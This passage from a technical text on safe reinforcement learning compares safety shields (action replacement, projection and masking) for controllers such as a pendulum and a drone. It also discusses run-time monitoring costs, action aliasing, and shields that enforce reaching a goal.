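| Added later, fewest corrections | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Added later, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Added later, learner's preferred substitute | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Active during training | 6,912 | – |

Choosing better substitutes for the actions the shield blocked lowered the cost by at most 5%, while training under the shield lowered it by 39%. A controller trained without the shield may rely on actions that the shield later forbids. Penalizing crashes did not solve this problem, because the unshielded learners still violated the safety rules.

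In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared three ways to enforce safety during training. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or a backup controller's action. Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, and masking restricts the learner's choice to safe actions. They tested all three with five learning algorithms on an inverted pendulum and on a drone that flies in a vertical plane and has six state variables. They trained each combination ten times and used the same control-invariant set for all methods.

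Replacement, projection and masking all kept every run safe, but unprotected learners still violated the limits after they had stopped improving. On the drone, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking and needed the fewest corrections. Adding a constant penalty for each correction improved both replacement and projection, which then earned more reward on average than the unprotected learners.

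The poor result for masking applies only to one simple version for continuous actions, in which Krasowski and colleagues approximated the safe actions by a box with the same centre as the full range of actions. If the actions in the running example ranged from −2 to 2, any such box would be centred on 0 and could not fit below −0.9. With a short list of discrete actions, masking was easy to implement and performed well.

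The training data also have to suit the algorithm. PPO, the algorithm that Sun and Shoukry used for their robot car, assumes that it learns from its own choices. TD3, another common algorithm, can learn from any action. The results for the pendulum with projection show the difference. PPO here chooses from a list of discrete actions:

| Action used for learning | PPO reward | PPO steps corrected | TD3 reward | TD3 steps corrected |
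|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.15 | 3% | −0.07 | 0% |
| Proposed action, with penalty | −0.14 | 0% | −0.08 | 0% |
| Corrected action | −0.52 | 28% | −0.07 | 0% |

These figures come from 30 runs after training. In four of the six cases the shield had almost nothing to correct, which suggests that a well-trained controller rarely needs a shield on a task this simple.

Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable optimisation problem, because small numerical errors can leave that problem without a solution. Projection can also give different proposed actions the same reward. At x = 3 in the running example, it replaces both u = 0 and u = −0.5 with an action just below −0.9, so the learner gets no signal that u = −0.5 was closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing.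 The paper compares training that treats the projection as part of the environment with training that treats it as part of the controller, and finds that the strategy for handling aliasing matters in both.

Later work confirms that safeguards can slow learning. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies training that computes gradients through a simulator. In this setting, unmodified safeguards lowered performance even when the best action was safe, and adding a regularisation term mostly helped. *X-Safe* (2026), a safeguard for robot arms, avoids projection because projection often makes learning and operation unstable, and instead keeps the direction of motion that the controller proposed.

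### Monitoring or no monitoring

Sun and Shoukry consider it an advantage that their controller needs no online monitoring. A shield has to produce a correct output in time at every step, and its designer has to trust its code, its stored table or model, and the processor it runs on.

The amount of computation needed at run time depends on the shield. A table needs one lookup. Masking without a table checks every action, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of actions. Projection solves an optimisation problem at each step, and model predictive shielding simulates up to N steps. Sun and Shoukry's criticism that run-time methods need a lot of computation therefore holds for some shields but not for tables, which need it only when they are built.

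Their own controller also has to determine which cell the state is in at run time, because it switches to that cell's local network. Position errors can therefore cause mistakes in this controller as well as in a shield.

A shield stays valid when the network changes because its proof doesn't depend on the network. For the same reason, it works with architectures that weight projection can't handle. Weight projection has to be repeated after every update to the network, and it can fail.

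A monitor can also check the model. Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Fulton and Platzer in which one monitor restricts the actions and a second compares the observed transitions with the model's predictions. If a car's tyres grip less than the model assumes, the second monitor can detect the difference, which weight projection alone cannot do.

The main argument for enforcement during training is that the system carries out the network's own actions without later correction, so the designer can measure the network's performance before deployment. Training under an active shield has much the same benefit, as the cruise-control results show, but the shield still has to run after training.

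### Reaching the goal under a shield

A safety shield does not make the system reach its goal. In the running example, a network that outputs −0.225 at x = 1.5 keeps the state at 1.5 forever. The action is safe, so the shield never corrects it. Penalizing corrections doesn't help either, because the shield makes none.

A safety shield intervenes at the last moment when it can still prevent a violation. A requirement to reach a goal has no such moment if it sets no deadline, so Alshiekh and colleagues limit their method to safety properties.

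A shield can enforce arrival when there is a deadline. Suppose the system has to reach the goal from [1, 3] within ten steps. Every controller that uses only laws from P₃, the smaller family from the liveness example, arrives within four steps. A shield could therefore guarantee arrival by allowing any safe action for the first six steps and only laws from P₃ for the last four. It would need to count the steps, just as the shield for the water tank has to store when the valve last changed.

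*Follow the STARs* (2025) presents run-time shields for all ω-regular properties, including requirements without a deadline such as "eventually reach A" and "visit A again and again". The shield works on a finite game graph and steers a learned policy towards the required behaviour while still letting it earn reward. Earlier work of this kind fixed the strength of the shield's intervention in advance, but this method can adjust it while the system runs and can also adapt to changes in the specification or the graph. Applying the method to a car or a robot would first require an abstraction in which the goal is certain to be reachable. Self-loops and false cycles in that abstraction would cause the same problems for the shield as for a proof of arrival.
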